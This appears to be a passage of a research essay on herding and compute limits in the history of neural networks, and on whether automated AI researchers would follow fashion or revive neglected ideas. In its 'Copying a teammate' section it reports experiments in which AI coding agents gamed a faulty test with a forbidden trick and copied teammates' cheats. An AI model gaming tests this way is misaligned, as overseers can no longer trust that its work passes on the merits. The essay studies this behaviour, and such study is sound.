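Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest looking for differences in practice between places that the facts don't explain. For example, in England in 1938, children's tonsils were removed half as often as the national average in some regions and three times as often in others, and investigators could find no reason except local medical opinion. The use of neural networks also varied between fields, since researchers working on reading documents used them and those working on recognizing objects in photographs mostly did not. But there were good reasons for this difference.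 Document images were small and had plenty of labels, which was not true of photographs until 2009.

None of these models may be needed to explain what happened in speech recognition. The hybrids lost a large test in 1998 and won on telephone speech in 2011, and the leading laboratories soon adopted them. Researchers who judged every method correctly from the published results would have behaved in much the same way. A sudden change of opinion is therefore poor evidence of earlier herding, because the results may have changed just as suddenly. A long delay between good results and the response to them is stronger evidence. In vision, that delay was about a year if it is counted from the first Swiss wins, or eight years if the NORB results on images of toys should already have been convincing.

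### Herding is easier to see afterwards

In the models, we know from the start which method is better. Researchers in 2000 did not, so they could not tell from inside the community whether a cascade was right or wrong. In the 60% example, someone who copied the crowd was right 63% of the time, slightly more often than someone who trusted only her own experiment.

People also remember unpopular ideas that proved right better than those that proved wrong. Kitcher gives an example of each. Alexander du Toit was one of the few geologists who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when most thought it physically impossible, and he turned out to be right. A handful of chemists were still trying to save the phlogiston theory of burning in the 1790s, and they were wrong. Most unpopular ideas are probably wrong too, and a field that gave each of them many researchers would waste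 most of its effort.

The models also usually treat the better method as fixed, whereas neural networks improved every year because computers did. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, each person's private evidence is right 90% of the time, and there is a 5% chance that the right choice changes after 100 people have chosen. The chance that people's behavior changes is more than 9%, because the possibility of a change makes them look at their own evidence again. Researchers who knew that computers were doubling in speed every 18 months had a similar reason to test neural networks again every few years, even if they had been right to reject them the first time.

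A planner like Kitcher's could have assigned people to neural networks without knowing that the approach would succeed. In the chemists' example, model building deserved 43 of the 100 people although it was only half as promising as X-rays. But the planner would have needed to know how much more 50 neural network groups could achieve than a dozen, given the computers of the time. For photographs, the difference was probably very small in 1995 and quite large by 2008.

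## What does the delay say about compute as a limit on automated AI research?

Researchers now face the planner's problem again, because AI systems already do part of the work at leading AI companies. Suppose automated AI researchers, meaning AI systems that do AI research with little human direction, become so plentiful that labor is no longer scarce, while experiment compute, the computing power for testing research ideas, stays the same. Progress might then speed up enormously or hardly at all. A large speedup seems likely if neural networks succeeded late because too few people worked on them. But if slow computers caused the delay, extra researchers would mostly have waited for results, and automated ones might do the same.

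### Labor and compute in one formula

Economists usually treat this as a question about how well one input can replace another. They use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute and L is research labor. All three equal 1 today, and K and L each have a weight of 1/2. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). The higher it is, the more easily labor can replace compute.

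If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1. With compute fixed at 1, the formula becomes 2/(1 + 1/L). A hundred times as much labor raises the pace from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of labor can raise it above 2. If the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, so a hundred times as much labor makes progress ten times as fast, and adding labor can raise the pace without limit.

| Elasticity | ρ | Pace with 100 times the labor | Pace with unlimited labor |
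|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 35 | no ceiling |

### Davidson's case for a weak limit

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies to critics who took an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. At that value, even unlimited labor would make AI progress only about six times as fast. Other economic estimates Davidson had heard of imply maximum speedups of between 2 and 100 times.

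Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. The factory estimates come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed by a factor of about two, not thousands. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because people eventually reorganize production around whatever is plentiful. Finally, AI research uses compute to run experiments, which need less of it as algorithms improve, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips.

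Davidson also thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible, because unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, make them smaller and stop failing ones early. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This argument is partly circular, because he uses a guess about the ceiling to choose ρ in a formula that was meant to estimate the ceiling. He adds that the exact value within this range matters little at first. But with a thousand times the labor, research goes about 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0.

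The argument about experiments that need less compute is more convincing, and the history of neural networks has a good example. In 1993 the Bell Labs group used short training runs to predict the result of a three-week run. This method replaced some of the computing, though the group still made the long run to check the prediction.

### Conflicting estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that a company chooses the cheapest mix of labor and compute, so it uses relatively more of whichever gets cheaper. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company will use about three times as much compute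 per employee if the elasticity is 0.5, and a hundred times as much if it is 2.

Compute got much cheaper, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity was 2.58. But their largest models also grew, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive, and the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

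Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Their method requires this ratio to be constant, though not necessarily a third, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The size of the ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments, though the two sources may define training differently.

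The choice between the two versions matters a great deal for whether progress could keep accelerating by itself. Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and F is the research effort from the production function. The exponent φ is lower if ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7. If the elasticity is above 1, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, F grows along with A, and progress explodes because φ + λ is more than 1. If the elasticity is below 1, F reaches its ceiling, and progress explodes only if φ alone is more than 1. In that case a fixed number of human researchers would also have been enough, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

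Davidson could answer that F has no fixed ceiling if better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. This answer holds if researchers can keep learning from experiments on models as capable as today's. It fails if experiments must match the size of the largest models, because better algorithms then make both more capable without changing the number of full-size experiments researchers can run. Much of the dispute is about how small an experiment can be and still be informative.

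### Ideas that work best at large scale

Some methods help much more in large models than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their comparison of language models to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly what the trend among notable models gives for 2023. They estimated that training at that scale had become about 3,360 times as efficient as with the older LSTM. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for a factor of roughly 1,300. The other changes they counted together contributed a factor of 2.6.

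The transformer's advantage also grew simply because training runs got larger, from an estimated 77-fold or so at the scale of 2017 to at least 352-fold at the scale of 2023. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, that part of the progress would not have happened, however many researchers there were. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that existing models of an intelligence explosion count such gains as the result of research effort, and so probably exaggerate what more researchers could do.

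Ho is also cautious about this result because Gundlach and colleagues tested small models and extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. Ho adds that much recent progress may have come from better training data, which AI systems might be able to produce without larger training runs.

Josephson (2025) goes further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, arguing that researchers need a lot of compute even to discover the largest advances. His group tested several methods on a small version of the language model GPT-2. Three methods that work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, while the transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Another method, multi-query attention, saves memory, but it made no difference to training the small model and became important only when models grew so large that memory ran short.

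Discovering the transformer did not take a big computer. According to Barnett, the original experiments ran on a single machine with eight graphics processors and used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 85 times what AlexNet needed. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the transformer had an eightfold advantage in very small models. An idea that is most useful at large scale can therefore still be easy to notice at a small one. Barnett calculates that about half of the 36 techniques he studied could have been developed on eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, even without any effort to use less compute.

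But Barnett counts only the papers that introduced each technique, and someone still has to find out which promising ideas work in a large model. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at larger scale. Automated researchers would produce more ideas to test in large models, but with fixed compute they could not run more of these tests, so they would have to get better at choosing which ideas to test.

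### Estimates from 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and instead measures AI systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute, each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points, which compounds to about 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is very likely too high. However, the gain per point seems to be increasing.

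Automated researchers also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total compute is fixed, running more automated researchers leaves less compute for experiments, so the formula's assumption that labor can grow while experiment compute stays the same is too optimistic.

A newer calculation, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves out experiments and models research as many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which still need people. It assumes an elasticity between tasks of 0.61, which would impose a ceiling if the division of tasks were fixed, but the ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks. Progress accelerates indefinitely if AI takes over tasks quickly enough and the work it does per chip grows fast enough each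 year. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations with different plausible inputs.

Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, and that his model does not cover limits on training or experiments. The figure is therefore most useful for the narrower question of whether AI labor can replace human labor quickly enough. Experiments might still hold progress back in many of the simulations where it can.

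More compute would not remove every limit either. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) observes that twice as many factories can make twice as many goods, but two research teams may make the same discovery. Doubling both researchers and compute may therefore not double progress.

Davidson and Ho make similar forecasts despite their different arguments. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that, without more hardware, better software will multiply what a given amount of compute can do by 100,000 within a year. Ho, who expects compute to be a strong limit, puts the chance of such a gain at about 15%.

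### What neural networks add to the dispute

If computers had stayed as fast as they were in 1989, an unlimited supply of brilliant neural network researchers could have made up for some of the missing compute on a small problem, but not nearly enough on a large one. They could have done much better on digit recognition, as Karpathy's rebuilt digit reader showed. But training AlexNet on LeCun's Sun workstation would have taken about 60,000 years, and more than 1,300 even with the 44-fold reduction in training compute that researchers had achieved by 2019.

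By 2011 the shortage was no longer of compute but of interested researchers. Graphics cards were cheap and ImageNet was available, but LeCun reportedly could not find a student to enter its contest. A few more interested groups might have brought neural networks' success forward by a year.

The same low elasticity of substitution between labor and compute can explain both the 1989 and the 2011 cases, so the elasticity need not have risen between them. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the labor raises output by about half a percent when there is a hundred times as much labor as compute, but by 98% when there is a hundred times as much compute as labor. Neglect can therefore delay a field even when labor is a very poor substitute for compute, if the field is short of labor at the time. So showing that neglect caused part of the delay would not show that automated researchers could do without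 more compute.

The history gives a little more evidence about whether experiments must grow with the largest models. The 1989 digit reader took three days to train and AlexNet took five to six, although AlexNet needed about seven million times as much computation. Computers had become millions of times faster, yet a group could run no more of its largest experiments in a year than before. This fits Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which compute and labor are hard to substitute for each other. But it may show only how long researchers are willing to wait, since they tend to choose the largest network they can train in a few days.

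Researchers could predict from smaller experiments that a larger LeNet would help, but someone who tested better starting weights only on handwritten digits might have abandoned the idea. An automated researcher with little compute for experiments would face the same problem, though it could run many more small tests before giving up on an idea.

The comparison with today is limited because perhaps a dozen groups worked on neural networks then, and a decisive experiment needed only two graphics cards. The first groups to join such a small field can make easy discoveries that nobody has looked for. AI research now has plenty of people and money, so automated researchers would mostly work on subjects where others have already found the easy improvements. They could still make easy discoveries by working on subjects that people have ignored.

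Compute also kept getting cheaper throughout the delay, so supporters of neural networks could eventually succeed by waiting. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not count on waiting to help. One case from such different conditions cannot determine the size of the elasticity, and is weaker evidence than a direct experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

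## Would automated researchers revive neglected ideas or follow the fashion?

Automated AI researchers could make easy discoveries in neglected subjects, but only if they chose to work on them. In the 1990s and 2000s, most human researchers chose not to work on neural networks. An automated researcher would not share some of their reasons for avoiding a subject, but it would have learned to do research from their writing.

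### The case for revival

A doctoral student in 2002 could read a few hundred papers and needed to publish within a few years. An AI system can search far more of the literature, including papers from fields the student's supervisor never looked at, and it has no career to risk on an unpopular idea. It can also try many small ideas at once. A dropout experiment on handwritten digits would have taken a PC in 2002 about two weeks, and a modern graphics card can do the same arithmetic in minutes. Automated researchers could also record every failure, so that others could distinguish untried ideas from ones that had failed repeatedly.

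These systems' choices already matter. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers and found that, when exploring research directions, the academics often asked the AI what to investigate.

Few revivals have been documented. One of the clearest cases of AI recovering overlooked work is from mathematics. In October 2025, researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems of Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. An OpenAI executive first announced them as new solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. The model was useful because it found papers he had missed.

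In medicine, two AI research assistants, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, propose hypotheses and experiments. According to Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?*, their makers hope they will find new uses for approved drugs. That would be closer to reviving a neglected idea, since perhaps nobody has tried the drug for that use. But Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, point out that such projects had tested only one or two AI-generated ideas experimentally. Nobody seems to have documented an AI system taking up a method that most of a field had abandoned and making it beat the popular one, as human researchers did with convolutional networks.

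### 4,000 ideas, about 200 of them different

A language model learns from a literature in which a popular method has thousands of papers and a neglected one has a few dozen. Its developers then train it to give answers that people rate highly, so it can learn to tell people what they want to hear even though, unlike a human researcher, it has no career to advance.

Many copies of one model may also make the same judgments. Suppose each of 100 human laboratories has an independent 2% chance of deciding that a neglected method deserves a serious try. The chance that at least one of them tries it is 87%. If 100 copies of a model all make the same decision, and that decision has a 2% chance of favoring the method, the chance that any of them tries it is still 2%.

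Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, measured how much one model repeats itself. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics, such as how to reduce bias in language models. Each prompt included ten relevant papers and the titles of the earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them. A program then scored each pair of ideas for similarity and counted an idea as a duplicate if it scored above 0.8 with any earlier one. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were not duplicates, and new ideas became rarer as the model generated more.

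Two hundred ideas on one topic is still more than most researchers could write. In a blind review by 79 researchers, the best of the AI ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, while ideas from 49 human experts scored 4.84. Most of the experts had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The duplicates matter more for a laboratory that hopes to benefit from running thousands of copies, because most of the extra copies would repeat ideas that others had already proposed.

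In the later study, Si and his colleagues tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying one out. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
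| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

With so few projects, the two groups' final scores did not differ reliably. But the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure, so experts had overrated those ideas before they were tested. The model dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current ones, but the experiment also shows how poorly experts can judge an untested idea.

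### A preference for combining things

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared newer models' ideas with those in 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They gave those earlier papers' titles and abstracts to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the human and AI ideas by type.

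About 12% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47 to 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and 23 to 39% of the AI ones. People tried more often than the models to explain something, measure it or find out where it fails. Given six papers on kernel methods in 2004, a model with this tendency would probably have proposed a new combination of kernels.

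The true difference may be smaller. The models were prompted to look for gaps across several papers, which encouraged them to connect those papers. The human ideas had also gone through months of work and peer review, while the AI ideas were first attempts.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Running models from several companies would not help much if they all favored the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argued that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers reportedly formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

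Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 newer models and found one dominant answer and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, but some responses compared time to a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle. They also objected that the original paper had measured similarity by comparing answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which naturally have little in common. Among pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, 20 to 32% still scored above 0.8, the level the original paper had treated as convergence. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Nobody has collected human answers for comparison.

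The same objection applies to the duplicates among the research ideas. Si and colleagues also used a cutoff of 0.8, and all the ideas on a topic followed the same template, which makes even quite different ideas score as more similar. But they used a different similarity measure and chose the cutoff after looking at examples, so their count of 200 may be about right, but it is probably not exact.

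Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 AI systems propose hypotheses for real research problems, based on recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. 6,749 of the papers' authors rated the hypotheses. Models that answer at once proposed very similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed hypotheses that differed more from one another's and from the scientists'. This suggests that some of the sameness found in 2024 was a weakness of older models.

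All the models proposed null hypotheses (that something has no effect) even less often than the scientists did. That could matter for neglected ideas, since people often neglect an idea because of a false belief about it. One such null hypothesis would have been that poor local minima do little harm to large networks.

### Going where the data is

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, of which about 311,000 used AI. They placed the papers in a mathematical space where those on similar subjects are close together, and found that random batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of the space than random batches of other papers. AI use was also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists. But scientists who used AI published three times as many papers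 as other scientists and received almost five times as many citations. James Evans, who co-wrote the study, said in a report carried by the radio station WKMS (2026) that it would be "a public goods problem" if everyone relied on AI to suggest directions.

This is weak evidence about automated researchers. Most of the papers used AI as a tool for analyzing data, and the most common methods included SVMs and convolutional networks. The study also left out computer science. Researchers use methods that need data in subjects that have it, so the narrower range of AI papers does not show that AI drew anyone away from other subjects.

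Hao and colleagues found that the narrowing happened because AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. A topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference. Automated AI researchers would have a similar reason to prefer problems with a ready-made dataset and a quick test. In 2004 they would have found it much easier to improve a score on Caltech-101 than to spend two years collecting photographs.

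### What AI reviewers prefer

A laboratory with thousands of AI-written proposals will probably want AI to review them too. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI reviews of papers focused on technical validity and gave less attention to novelty than expert reviews did. Other studies suggest that AI judges have trouble recognizing novelty. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the best AI judge agreed with the experts on which ideas were good 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time. Bao and colleagues found that existing automated methods did little better than chance at picking the more novel of two hypotheses. There is less direct evidence that AI reviewers reward ideas for being familiar.

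That preference may come from human judges. The scientists in Bao's survey were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated those hypotheses as less novel. A hypothesis's likelihood of being true affected their willingness more than twice as strongly as its novelty. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the ratings, and it picked the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time, so AI can learn to recognize novelty. But a model trained to predict which ideas scientists want to adopt would learn to prefer familiar ones.

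### Copying a teammate

Automated researchers may also copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which are programs that work through a task with little supervision, copy one another's cheating. It reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code that had to pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty, and they could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. In the main team experiment, 4% of agents cheated when the team's shared record contained only honest work, and 94% did when it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw one cheated anyway.

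Copying a research direction differs from copying the trick, because a new direction seldom comes with working code and a clear pass mark. The trick was the only way to pass, and the record showed exactly how to do it. Much of the copying may therefore have been what a sensible programmer does with any working solution, except that a rule forbade it. A research team would waste a great deal of effort if nobody copied what worked.

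In Vaid's experiment, agents copied an identical cheat far more often when the record labeled it accepted than when it was labeled rejected or had no label. A shared log that marks some research directions as successes might draw agents to those directions in the same way, but Vaid tested only programming tasks. A closer experiment would ask agents to choose between two research methods and show them their teammates' choices, with or without the results behind those choices. If agents followed their teammates without seeing the results, they could start an informational cascade.

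### Too many ideas to test

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported a shift toward safer questions. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments. For automated AI researchers, the equivalent would be a shortage of compute for experiments.

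When there are more proposals than can be tested, someone has to choose among them, and fashion again affects the choice. A slight prejudice does more harm when few ideas can be tested. Suppose 500 of 10,000 proposals are unconventional but as good on average as the rest, and the judge marks them down by one standard deviation, roughly the distance between an average proposal and one at the edge of the top sixth. If there is enough compute to test half of all the proposals, about 85 of the unconventional ones are tested, rather than the 250 a fair judge would pick. If there is only enough for 100 tests, a fair judge would pick about five unconventional proposals, but the prejudiced judge picks 0.2 on average, or one every five rounds.

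Most neglected ideas probably are worse than average, so even a good judge would give many of them low marks. Nobody can tell whether a low mark is deserved or prejudiced without running the experiment. Small tests help, but they would miss ideas that work well only in large models.

### Remedies

Automated researchers may get better results if they try a wider variety of ideas. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,000 attempts by AI agents at 75 machine learning contests. Agents that started with a wider range of model types won more medals, but they also tended to run on better language models. The researchers therefore told some agents to propose similar ideas and left them otherwise much the same. The share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% for one type of agent and from 47.0% to 38.6%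 for another.

About half of that fall came from two contests in which the agents kept trying the same model and never got it to work. Variety helped partly because agents that failed to program one model could try another, and that benefit will shrink as agents get better at programming. *FML-bench* (2025) found a similar pattern on other research tasks. With the same language model, agents that explored more widely tended to do better, but when the same agent ran on different models, variety was not decisive.

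A laboratory could reserve 10 of every 100 tests for ideas that its judges rank low, chosen at random from those that pass a basic check. If the judges can hardly recognize a good unconventional idea, random selection would do little worse than they do. If one such idea in 200 is excellent, 20 rounds of 10 tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one. There is little direct evidence for this remedy. In the contests, one type of agent always built on its best solutions and had a medal rate of 45.5%, while the other also returned to options it had explored less and had a rate of 47.0%. These rates are too close to show that exploration helped, but the contests lasted only a day, and a neglected method may need years.

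All nine models in Chen's comparison preferred combining things, so using several of them together would not remove that preference. A mixed team might do more to stop bad conduct from spreading. When Vaid showed models a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while most of the other models often copied the cheat.

Isolating teams can protect a human research community because its members start with different opinions, but identical copies of a model don't. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, found that separate sessions of GPT-4o that each produced one idea gave much less variety, presumably because each session began with the obvious answer. Giving the model different personas and constraints increased the variety, though people working without AI still had the most diverse ideas. Separate teams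 of automated researchers would therefore need different instructions, data or models. Even then, ideas can spread quickly between specialists. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents* gave agents different roles, and in 76 of the 86 cases in one run where a proposal built on an earlier one, the two came from different roles.

*On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* describes an experiment with over 300,000 ideas from three recent models. More reasoning made ideas on the same subject 13 to 36% more varied, by a measure based on wording and meaning. Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, increased variety about as much with far less computing. AI judges saw no loss of quality, but nobody has tested whether the ideas differ in ways that matter scientifically. *IDEAgent* (2026) searches for quality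 and variety together. A common way to do this is to keep the best idea of each kind instead of the best ideas overall. In 2004, this method would have kept the best neural network idea even if every SVM idea had scored higher, provided somebody had counted neural networks as a separate kind.

### A test with a model from 2004

A model trained only on text from before 2005 could show whether it would have pursued neural networks in 2004, which today's models cannot do because their training data covers AlexNet. Its makers would have to remove web pages that people edited later and old papers with new introductions, since a single reference to deep learning could reveal that neural networks later succeeded.

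The model would get a list of problems from that time, such as recognizing objects, transcribing telephone calls and translating text, along with approaches to each problem taken from conference programs. For each problem, it would divide 100 researchers among the approaches for the next five years. If its division closely matched each approach's share of recent papers, it would be following the fashion. Some runs could include the NORB comparison, which appeared in 2004, and others could leave it out. A model that responded to evidence should assign more researchers to neural networks after reading the comparison. Running many copies would show how often they disagree.

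A test of whether a model can identify promising neglected ideas must include unpopular approaches that later failed. Otherwise a model that rated every unpopular idea highly would score well on neural networks but be useless in practice. The test also needs dozens of problems, because one correct guess could be luck.

In a second stage, the model could run its own experiments on handwritten digits, using no more computing power than a dozen PCs of the time could have supplied. That would have been enough to try rectified units, better starting weights and dropout. The test would show whether the model found any of these and recognized their value from a small improvement.

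A poor result could just mean that the model was not capable enough, since much less text from before 2005 is available to train it on. To check this, the same team could train a second model of equal size on an equal amount of text that runs to 2015 and give it the same problems. If the second model chose well and the first did not, the first probably lacked hindsight rather than ability. If both chose badly, the test would provide little evidence about whether such models follow fashion.
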